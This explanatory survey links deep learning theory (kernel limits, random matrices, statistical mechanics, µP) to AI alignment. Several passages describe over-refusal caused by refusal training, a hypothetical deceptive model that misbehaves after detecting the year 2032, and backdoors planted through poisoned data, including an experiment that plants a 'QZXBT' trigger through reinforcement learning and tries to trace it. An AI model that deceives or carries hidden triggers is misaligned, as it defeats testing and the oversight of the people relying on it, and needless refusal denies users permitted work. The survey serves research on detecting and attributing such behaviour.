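# Random matrices, kernel limits and statistical mechanics in deep learning theory, and their bearing on AI alignment

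## What the tools are and what would count as bearing on alignment

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of how artificial neural networks learn from data and how they behave on new data. One branch takes its methods from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that explains the bulk behaviour of matter, such as pressure or magnetism, from the motion of enormous numbers of particles. These methods are a natural fit because a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers that influence one another during training, too many to follow individually.

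Physicists and mathematicians have brought four sets of tools to deep learning theory. Infinite-width limits describe a network whose layers have so many neurons that the random differences between them average out. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces the many interacting neurons with one typical neuron, driven by averages that its own behaviour must reproduce. Random matrix theory gives the eigenvalues that a large matrix of pure noise would have, so researchers can identify real structure by comparison. Stochastic differential equations model training as a continuous descent on the loss with random noise added.

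AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *You Are What You Eat*. They point out that most current methods work on the system indirectly, through its training data. Engineers fine-tune a model on chosen examples or on human preferences, and the data then shape what forms inside it. A theory that could predict the result would be very useful to them. The four sets of tools could be good mathematics without providing even part of such a theory.

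### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ (an image, say, or a stretch of text coded as numbers) into an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the plainest design the neurons sit in layers, and Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, write the value of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ as

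$$z_i^{l}(x) = b_i^{l} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{l}\,\phi\big(z_j^{l-1}(x)\big).$$

Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the $n$ neurons below it by weights $W$, sums the results, and adds a constant $b$. The function $\phi$ makes the response nonlinear; a common choice is $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU. Without $\phi$, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The number $n$ of neurons in a hidden layer is the network's width, and the values that an input produces in the hidden layers are its hidden representation.

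Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve whose variance shrinks as $1/n$. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, averaged over all of them. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating one small step,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction of steepest increase and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so in practice engineers estimate it at each step from a small random batch of examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and the batches make it noisy.

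Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, while scientists in most fields cannot measure their subjects so completely. They say the equations of motion are known but hard to understand because they are nonlinear, coupled and number in the billions.

### Why very large systems are simpler to describe

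A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, each moving erratically, yet the ideal gas law $PV = nRT$ (where $n$ is the amount of gas, not a width) relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it describes finite amounts of real gas very well because random fluctuations average out. When many independent parts contribute to a total, the relative size of its fluctuations falls as one over the square root of the number of parts. For the litre of air, that is less than one part in a hundred billion.

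Width plays the same role in a network, though less completely. If we treat the neurons as independent, a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons gives fluctuations of about $1/64$, or 1.6%. Fluctuations this small make an infinite-width theory a sensible starting point, but they still matter enough that much of the literature deals with finite-width corrections.

The simplest case needs only the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent random terms approaches a bell curve. Take a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Its output is a sum of $n$ independent terms, each with variance proportional to $1/n$. As Bahri and colleagues show, when $n$ goes to infinity the outputs for any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance between the outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

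$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big].$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the constants, $\sigma_w^2/n$ is the variance of the output weights, and $u$ and $v$ are the values of one hidden neuron on the two inputs. A kernel is a function like $K$ that measures how similar two inputs are. So a random network with any number of weights reduces to one function of two inputs, and deeper networks reduce the same way, with one formula per layer. But because the randomness comes from drawing the weights, the formula describes a whole population of untrained networks, while alignment work concerns a single trained network.

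Physicists call the few averaged quantities that describe the state of a large system its order parameters. In a bar of iron, the order parameter is the magnetization, the degree to which the atoms' tiny magnets point the same way on average. The magnetization falls as the bar heats up, reaching zero at about 770 °C. A phase transition is an abrupt change in an order parameter as some control parameter, here the temperature, passes a threshold. In a finite system the change is steep but smooth, and it becomes truly abrupt only in the limit of infinite size. For a neural network, a natural order parameter is the average overlap between the neurons' weights and the direction in the data that matters for the task. But Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that, in the passage from networks whose features stay fixed to networks whose features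 change, both the right order parameter and the existence of a sharp transition depend on the model.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose that someone records $D$ quantities on each of $N$ occasions, for instance the values of $D$ neurons on $N$ inputs, and computes the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues give the variance of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. If the $D$ quantities are independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, every direction truly has variance $\sigma^2$, and with unlimited data all the eigenvalues would equal it. With limited data they spread out, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the exact shape of the spread. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) has it in a convenient form. Let $D$ and $N$ both grow with the ratio $\gamma = D/N$ held constant. The eigenvalues then fill the interval between

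$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\,(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma})^2$$

with density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2\gamma\,\lambda}.$$

If there are more dimensions than samples, a fraction $1-1/\gamma$ of the eigenvalues is zero. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the theorem for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and a finite fourth moment, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

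Take $D = 512$ and $N = 5{,}000$. Then $\gamma = 0.1024$ and $\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.32$, and for $\sigma = 1$ the edges are $0.68^2 \approx 0.46$ and $1.32^2 \approx 1.74$. Noise alone can therefore produce a direction with variance 1.7, which an analyst who didn't know the law might well mistake for a feature of the data. A direction with variance 3 is well above the upper edge, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it. With 50,000 samples the noise interval narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21, while with only 500 it stretches from almost zero to about 4.05, and 12 of the 512 eigenvalues are zero.

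Researchers call the continuous mass of noise eigenvalues the bulk, and the few that stand apart from it outliers. Most applications of random matrices to networks treat outliers as signal and the bulk as noise, but this can be wrong in both directions. A weak signal can stay inside the bulk, below a threshold that the theory can compute. An eigenvalue can also pass the upper edge without reflecting anything of interest, because the entries of real data are rarely independent. Huang and Deng point out that the law holds rigorously for sample covariance matrices with independent entries, but that the matrices describing the curvature of the loss around a trained network have bulks with heavier tails than it predicts.

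The formula for the edges also contains a phase transition. As the number of samples falls towards the number of dimensions, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the lower edge approaches zero. Ordinary linear regression inverts the covariance matrix, and inverting eigenvalues near zero gives very large numbers, so small errors in the data become large errors in the fitted coefficients. Test error peaks where the model first has just enough freedom to fit its training set exactly, then falls again as the model gains more freedom, a pattern known as double descent. According to Huang and Deng, mathematicians have worked out this peak rigorously for linear regression and several kernel models, but have no complete theory of the same curve seen in experiments with deep nonlinear networks.

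### Lazy networks, rich networks and random jolts

Wide networks can train in two different ways, depending on how one scales their output. In one, the lazy regime, the weights and hidden representations barely change during training. The small weight changes still add up to a large change in the output, and training reduces to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input by weighting the training examples with a fixed kernel.

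In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the weights move far enough for the hidden representations to adapt to the task. Neurons specialize, the kernel changes during training, and the mathematics becomes much harder.

A small experiment, first run by Chizat and colleagues in 2019 and repeated by Simon and colleagues, compares the rich and lazy regimes. A "teacher" network with three neurons labels two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" with 200 neurons learns to match it. The only difference between runs is a constant that multiplies the student's output. When the constant was 0.1 (the rich regime), the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When it was 30 (the lazy regime), they hardly moved, though the loss still fell. Inspecting the hidden layer would therefore reveal the teacher's structure in the first student but little trace of it in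 the second. Any method that looks for learned features inside a model depends on the model being closer to the rich regime, but theorists could solve the lazy regime first.

Stochastic differential equations (SDEs) can model the noise in training. An SDE describes motion that combines a steady drift with random jolts. A simple one for a network's parameters is $d\theta = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$. Over a short time $dt$, the first term moves the parameters downhill by the gradient times $dt$, and the second adds a Gaussian jolt with variance $2T\,dt$ in every direction. $T$ acts as a temperature, so the parameters climb out of a shallow valley more easily when it is higher. The equation replaces a long sequence of discrete, noisy steps with continuous motion, which physicists have studied for a century. Huang and Deng warn that an equation with equal jolts in all directions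 models gradient descent with noise added by hand. The noise from random batches is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the parameters move, so the resulting motion need not settle into the equilibrium described by textbook statistical mechanics.

### From spin glasses to infinite width

In the 1980s, before deep learning, physicists noticed that a network that stores memories resembles a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting, random ways. Each stored memory corresponds to a low-energy arrangement, and the network recalls it by moving to that arrangement from a nearby starting point. Physicists later calculated the capacity of the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. Capacity here means the number of random examples it can fit for a given number of weights. These results described typical cases, while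 computer scientists at the time mostly sought worst-case guarantees, and the two traditions had little to do with each other.

Neither accounted for the deep networks of the 2010s, which had far more parameters than training examples and generalized better than the classical guarantees allowed. The current period begins around 2018. Radford Neal had shown in the 1990s that a random network of infinite width is a Gaussian process, with the kernel $K$ above, but his result covered only untrained networks. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues described training as well, in what later became known as the lazy regime. That same year, several groups found a different infinite-width limit for networks with one hidden layer, in which the features do change. By 2021 others had extended it to networks of any depth. Huang and Deng think the field's attention has since been shifting from fixed kernels towards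 theories, such as DMFT, that track how representations evolve. How much this work has contributed to practice is disputed.

### What alignment work wants to know about a trained model

Training data alone do not determine what a network learns, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. These settings can compute their answers differently internally and so give different answers on inputs unlike those in training. Alignment researchers want to know which solution training selects, since one may produce the intended behaviour and another may use a shortcut that gives the same results in every test.

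Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give this worry a mathematical form, from an approach to Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory. Each candidate solution receives a score, approximately

$$N\,\ell + c\,\log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ the solution's loss, and $c$ a measure of its complexity. The lower score wins. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one wins at every $N$. More troubling is the case in which the simpler solution is also slightly worse. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that its loss is higher by 0.01 and its complexity lower by 10. It then wins as long as $0.01\,N$ is less than $10\log N$, which holds up to about 9,100 examples, and only with more data does the accurate solution take over. So a data set can specify the intended behaviour perfectly and the statistics can still favour a crude substitute.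 The formula concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, however. Gradient descent need not end up where such a learner would, as the paper acknowledges, and that gap is the weak point of the argument.

A second worry is hidden triggers. Someone who can tamper with the training data may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. A trigger might also arise without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing helps little because the tester has no reason to try the input that triggers the behaviour.

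Harmful outputs can also be rare without having any single trigger, which makes them hard to rule out by testing. If a tester draws $N$ random inputs and sees no failure, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 failures over a billion uses. If the model later receives different kinds of input, behaviour that was rare in testing may become common. Researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, want to estimate the rate of unacceptable behaviour from the model's weights, even when no example has appeared in a sample.

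Sudden new abilities also matter for alignment, because if a capability appears abruptly as a model grows or trains for longer, safety tests on the previous version are a poor guide to the next. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes capability jumps among the phenomena that lack a predictive theory. It proposes searching for a few coarse-grained variables, in effect order parameters, and equations for how they change, so that researchers could predict where a training run is heading while there is still time to intervene.

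The physicists' methods suit this last worry better than the other three. Simon and colleagues describe the theory they see emerging as one of coarse, aggregate statistics, which aims more at accurate average-case predictions than at strict worst-case bounds. UK AISI points out that safety arguments about average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can steer a model into rare, unsafe states. Averaging makes large systems tractable, but a backdoor is designed not to show up in an average over inputs. It may still show up in some other average, such as the covariance of the model's internal activity, though this would need to be tested experimentally.

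### Three tests

Many papers suggest that physics will help with AI safety. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), for example, proposes an agenda for adapting renormalization, the physicists' procedure for discarding fine detail while keeping track of its effects at larger scales, so that researchers interpreting a network's internals can bound the influence of whatever they leave out. Such an agenda may be promising, but it is not yet a result, and three tests help distinguish the two.

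A result passes the *prediction test* if someone calculated a quantity from the theory before measuring it on a realistically trained network. The calculation must come first because a formula with a few free constants can be fitted to almost any smooth curve after the fact. The network should have learned from real data by something like the usual methods, since agreement on random weights or artificial data shows mainly that the algebra is right. Simon and colleagues hold their own programme to much the same standard by requiring claims that simple, repeatable measurements can support.

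A quantity passes the *relevance test* if it concerns one of the four worries: hidden triggers, rare harmful outputs, sudden abilities, or the choice among solutions that fit the data equally well. A formula for the best learning rate might give very accurate predictions and still concern none of them.

A result passes the *use test* only if someone has applied it to the concern in question, for example by building a detector with it or changing a training run because of it. A paragraph about safety at the end of a physics paper does not count.

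The tests are independent, so a result can do well on the later ones while failing the first. In 2026 ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented a way to estimate the average output of a plain layered network without running it, and for wide networks the estimates were more accurate than those from sampling. ARC developed the method for alignment, as an early step towards estimating rare failures, but the networks were untrained, with random weights.

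## The neural tangent kernel and the networks it describes

Neal's theorem about wide random networks covered only networks with one hidden layer. Around 2018, Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues independently extended it to deep networks by repeating the same averaging at each layer.

A Gaussian process can make predictions without gradient descent. If we drew random networks endlessly and kept only those that fit the training set, their average output at a new input would be a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the kernel. Nobody trains networks this way, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a different kernel describes gradient descent.

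### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Suppose the parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$. The first two terms of a Taylor expansion then approximate the network well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the parameters, though still nonlinear in $x$. With the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, one gradient step moves $\theta$ by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$. Substituting that into the linear formula gives the change in the output at any input:

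$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output for $x'$ also raise it for $x$. So if the network's output on a training example is too high, the gradient step lowers it there and, in proportion to $\Theta$, at every similar input.

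All this depends on the weights staying put, and width is what keeps them there. Take a single hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

with every weight of size about 1 at the start, and let $n = 10{,}000$. Each neuron then contributes about 0.01 to the output. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a total of about 1. Training can coordinate the changes so that they don't cancel. To raise the output by 1, it is enough to move each $v_j$ by 0.01, because $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. A one per cent change in each weight therefore changes the output completely, while the hidden layer and the gradients stay almost as they were. At a width of a million, the necessary change is 0.1%.

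Jacot and colleagues proved the limiting case. At finite width the NTK depends on the random draw of the weights and drifts during training, but at infinite width it converges to an explicit formula and stays constant. This is the lazy regime in its pure form: kernel regression with $\Theta$, a problem with no bad local minima. (Dividing the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ makes the weights move much further and restores feature learning.)

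### What the eigenvalues predict

A kernel has component functions $e_1(x), e_2(x), \dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, much as a covariance matrix has perpendicular directions, each with its own variance. We can write the target function as a sum $\sum_k c_k\,e_k(x)$. With plentiful data, the error in component $k$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$, so a component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a theoretical reason for stopping training early, before the network fits the slow components, which noise tends to dominate.

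With limited data the eigenvalues also determine how much the kernel can learn at all. Several groups have derived the test error averaged over random training sets of $N$ examples, among them Canatar and colleagues in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). For a kernel that fits its training set exactly, the result is

$$\text{test error} = \frac{\sum_k (1-L_k)^2 c_k^2 + \sigma^2}{1-\frac1N\sum_k L_k^2}, \qquad L_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},$$

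where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. $L_k$ is the fraction of component $k$ that the kernel learns on average, and one finds the constant $\kappa$ from the condition $\sum_k L_k = N$. That condition works like a budget. A training set of $N$ examples pays for $N$ components in total, and the budget goes to those with the largest eigenvalues, whether or not the target contains them.

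If the eigenvalues and the target's components both follow power laws, so does the error. Let $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$ and $c_k^2 \propto k^{-\beta}$, with both exponents above 1 and no noise. The kernel learns roughly the first $N$ components from $N$ examples, and the rest leave an error proportional to $N^{-(\beta-1)}$, as long as $\beta - 1$ is below $2\alpha$. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when $\beta = 1.5$ and 32 times as much when $\beta = 1.2$. Language-model loss also follows power laws, though not necessarily because of this mechanism.

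Simon and colleagues count these learning curves among the field's successes because they accurately predict the test performance of linearized networks once the calculation accounts for the structure of the input data. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports a supporting theorem that the generalization error of a sufficiently wide network is close to that of its kernel. The formula leaves no constants to fit to the error curve afterwards, as the prediction test requires. But the networks have to be in the lazy regime, and the usual training methods don't generally keep them there.

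### Double descent, worked through

The same formula explains the peak in test error at the point where a model can just fit its training set. Take ordinary linear regression on $D$ independent features of equal variance (isotropic features), with $\gamma = D/N$ as before. All $D$ eigenvalues are equal, so every component has the same $L$. Below the threshold, where $\gamma < 1$, there are enough examples for $L = 1$. Above it, the budget gives $L = N/D = 1/\gamma$. Putting these values into the formula and subtracting the noise in the test label itself gives a noise part of

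$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for } \gamma<1, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for } \gamma>1.$$

Random matrix theory gives the same answer. Below the threshold, label noise adds $\sigma^2\gamma$ times the average of $1/\lambda$ over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. For unit variance, that average is $1/(1-\gamma)$ by the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Above the threshold there is also a signal part, because the model has too few examples to learn all $D$ components. It equals $(1 - 1/\gamma)$ times $\lVert c\rVert^2$, the total size of the target.

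| $\gamma = D/N$ | Noise part, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Signal part, in units of $\lVert c\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.9 |

The noise part is as small at twice the threshold as at half of it. Extra features help by spreading the noise over many directions, each with a small coefficient, but they spread the signal too. If $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 4\sigma^2$, the two parts add up to $\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.5$, $10.4\sigma^2$ at 1.1, $3\sigma^2$ at 2 and $3.7\sigma^2$ at 10. This setup therefore accounts for the peak and the fall after it, but in this example the largest model is worse than the smallest. Explaining why very large networks often beat small ones requires either unequal eigenvalues, with the target concentrated in the directions that have the largest ones, or a target that small models cannot represent.

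### Where networks beat their kernels

The budget also shows why a fixed kernel can need far more data than a network that learns features. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates and point in uniformly random directions, and the target is a pure cubic function of one direction. A plain layered network starts with random weights that favour no direction, so its NTK gives the same eigenvalue to all 171,600 cubic components. Learning half of the target with this kernel therefore takes at least 85,800 examples. In the rich regime, neurons can turn towards the relevant direction, which takes only 100 numbers to specify. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that networks need fewer samples than kernels on targets of this sort, and they say that linearized models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

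Pretrained language models also show a gap between the network and its kernel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in masked words, with regression on the model's own NTK at the pretrained weights. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, fine-tuning reached 80.3% accuracy with 16 examples per class and 93.2% with 64, while the kernel reached 56.0% and 77.8%. Fine-tuning with 16 examples per class therefore did better than the kernel with 64. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class (65.7%) roughly matched the kernel with 64 (65.5%).

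### Fine-tuning is closer to linear

But these were the exceptions. Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel on 14 language tasks, and on 12 of them it consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the kernel scored 88.3% and the fine-tuned model 89.0%.

Matching accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning itself is linear, so the researchers also checked whether the linearized network recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed both checks. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and requiring only half of the improvement is generous. The experiments covered only classification with few examples, on one small model.

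Their explanation is that fine-tuning stays linear when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already. A prompt helps by turning the task into the kind of blank-filling the model was pretrained on, though the prompt for TREC was only a colon. Without a prompt, the kernel scored as much as 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points.

Fine-tuning is not always linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) try to make it linear by adding a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty keeps that distance below a fixed bound however long training runs, while the bound without it grows in proportion to training time. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearization still grows with time, and too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model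 worse.

A weaker kind of linearity holds more widely. In work published in 2025, Ren and Sutherland looked at single training steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula for how a step on the example $(x,y)$ changes the log-probabilities of the next token after another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

Here $G$ is the model's error on the training example, $K$ is the NTK at the current weights, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The neglected terms are of order $\eta^2$. Simon and colleagues cite this work and that of Malladi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear. But the formula recomputes the kernel at every step, so it would hold for any smooth network with small enough steps and doesn't show that the kernel stays fixed.

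The kernel is still useful for alignment, because alignment training consists of many gradient steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it to over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. If $K(x',x)$ is large, a step that teaches refusal on $x$ also changes the answer to $x'$.

Another case is the "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and one large gradient step, of size 1, pushes down only the last. The step raises each of the other raw scores in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the leading answer gains most. The probabilities become about 68%, 25%, 7% and 0.02%. If the second answer was the preferred one, it has become less likely because the model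 was trained to reject an answer it almost never gave. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect to such improbable rejected answers, which it calls easy negatives.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

If a trained model behaves badly, its developers would like to know which training examples are responsible. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. An influence function estimates the result from gradients. Let $B$ measure the behaviour (the log-probability of a harmful answer, for instance) and let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. If that example counted slightly more in training, $B$ would change at the rate

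$$I_i = -\nabla B^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If we replace $H$ by the identity matrix, we are left with the inner product of two gradients. That is the NTK between the behaviour and the training example, multiplied by the model's error on the example. Gradient-based data attribution is therefore NTK theory turned into a tool, and it inherits the assumption that the network is close to linear.

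TRAK, an algorithm that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, linearizes the trained network and randomly projects each gradient from millions or billions of dimensions down to a manageable number $k$. It then applies a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a regression. The projection works because it roughly preserves inner products.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculated the error at each stage of TRAK. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but linearization and severe projection can each add an error of the same order as the influence being estimated. TRAK's ranking of training examples can therefore differ a good deal from the true one. It still separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one, which may be enough for an investigator who only wants a list of suspect examples. The paper's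 main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually involves more parameters than examples.

Experiments on real networks have given mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites studies that found influence functions fragile, and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Retraining is therefore the decisive test, and in 2026 several groups applied it to harmful behaviour.

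Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more broadly. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of general test questions. They scored every training example for influence, removed a fifth of the data and retrained, with 12 runs per condition:

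- Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing.
- Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a text is, was less effective for choosing which examples to remove. Removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Similarity between gradients, with no Hessian, worked nearly as well as the full influence function, so the kernel accounts for most of the method's success here.

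So the scores carry information about the cause of the misbehaviour, but removing the worst fifth of the data still left four answers in ten misaligned. The scores also depend on the model. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model, but between different models the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on career and educational advice. Paulo and colleagues could not find a convincing account of what makes an example influential.

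Faster methods compete with gradient-based ones. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the influence function by replacing first the Hessian and then the kernel with the identity matrix. The resulting method, called the Vector Filter, measures only how far a training example's internal activations point along a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

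They tested the methods on OASST1, a collection of real assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised a judge's rating of its "evil" from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter rated safest also brought the score to 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. No other method did better. The gradient methods were more reliable when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour in question. On a data set of faulty mathematics solutions, for example, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to pick out the harmful examples.

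Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, also work with activations. They discover harmful changes in a model's behaviour by clustering, so they don't need to name the trait beforehand. They then trace those changes to training examples and check the result by retraining.

Hidden triggers are a harder target. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another, "frobnitz". After a short supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning strengthened the link by giving a bonus to some of the sampled answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal then asked whether gradient methods could find the answers that had received the bonus.

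They scored more than four times better than chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the trigger, did as well or better in two of three runs. This is because the training method learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt. The bonus creates such differences, so steps with planted rewards tend to have large gradients whatever the model is learning from them.

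When Nautiyal scored individual answers and corrected for their fluency, the results changed from run to run. In one run the score for the gradient's direction was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, but it fell to 0.53 on a fresh sample of answers from the same model. One signal held in all three runs. The gradient from the trigger's own tokens lined up with a target gradient taken from places where "QZXBT" occurred in real answers, although this alignment disappeared when the gradient was averaged over a whole answer. Building that target requires already knowing the planted word, which someone searching a model for an unknown backdoor would not know.

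## Choosing learning rates for large models from small ones

Before training starts, engineers must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights, which gradient descent does not adjust. A bad choice can slow training or make the loss diverge. Engineers can try hundreds of combinations on a small model, but this is too expensive on a very large one, and the best settings for a small model often fail on a bigger one. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, is a set of rules for changing these settings with the network's width, so that values tuned on a small network remain close to the best for a large one. A LessWrong post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, calls µP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory.

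### From random networks to µP

Two lines of work led to µP, and confusingly both go by the name of mean-field theory. One came from Google Brain, where Poole and colleagues and Schoenholz and colleagues studied how signals travel through random, untrained networks. At infinite width the neurons' values are Gaussian, so it is enough to follow their variances and covariances from layer to layer. For a ReLU network without added constants, the variance $q_l$ of a neuron's value in layer $l$ obeys

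$$q_{l+1} = \tfrac12\,\sigma_w^2\,q_l.$$

If $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, the variance halves at every layer and falls to about a billionth of its initial value after 30 layers. If $\sigma_w^2 = 3$, it grows almost 200,000-fold over the same 30 layers. Only $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ keeps it constant. Calculations like this help engineers initialize a deep network well, but they do not describe training.

The other line of work did describe training. It began in 2018 with the feature-learning limit for networks with one hidden layer, in which the output is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Four groups (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos) showed that the population of neurons then follows a deterministic equation. For several years it was unclear how to extend this to deeper networks. Some proposals used initial weights so small that, in the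 limit, the network never left its starting point.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, solved the problem by classifying every way the settings can scale as powers of the width $n$. They write each layer's weights as $W = n^{-a}w$, initialize the trainable parameters $w$ with variance $n^{-2b}$, and set the learning rate to $\eta\,n^{-c}$, where $a$ and $b$ can differ between layers. Training diverges as the network widens if $c$ is too small, and the network's output never changes if $c$ is too large. Yang and Hu proved that every choice in between leads to either feature learning or the fixed kernel of the lazy regime, never both.

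The default scaling in common software gives a kernel limit. Its learning rate must shrink as $1/n$ with the width $n$ to keep training from blowing up, and an infinitely wide network then learns no features. Among the scalings that allow feature learning, µP lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up. For a single hidden layer, µP reduces to the mean-field limit of 2018.

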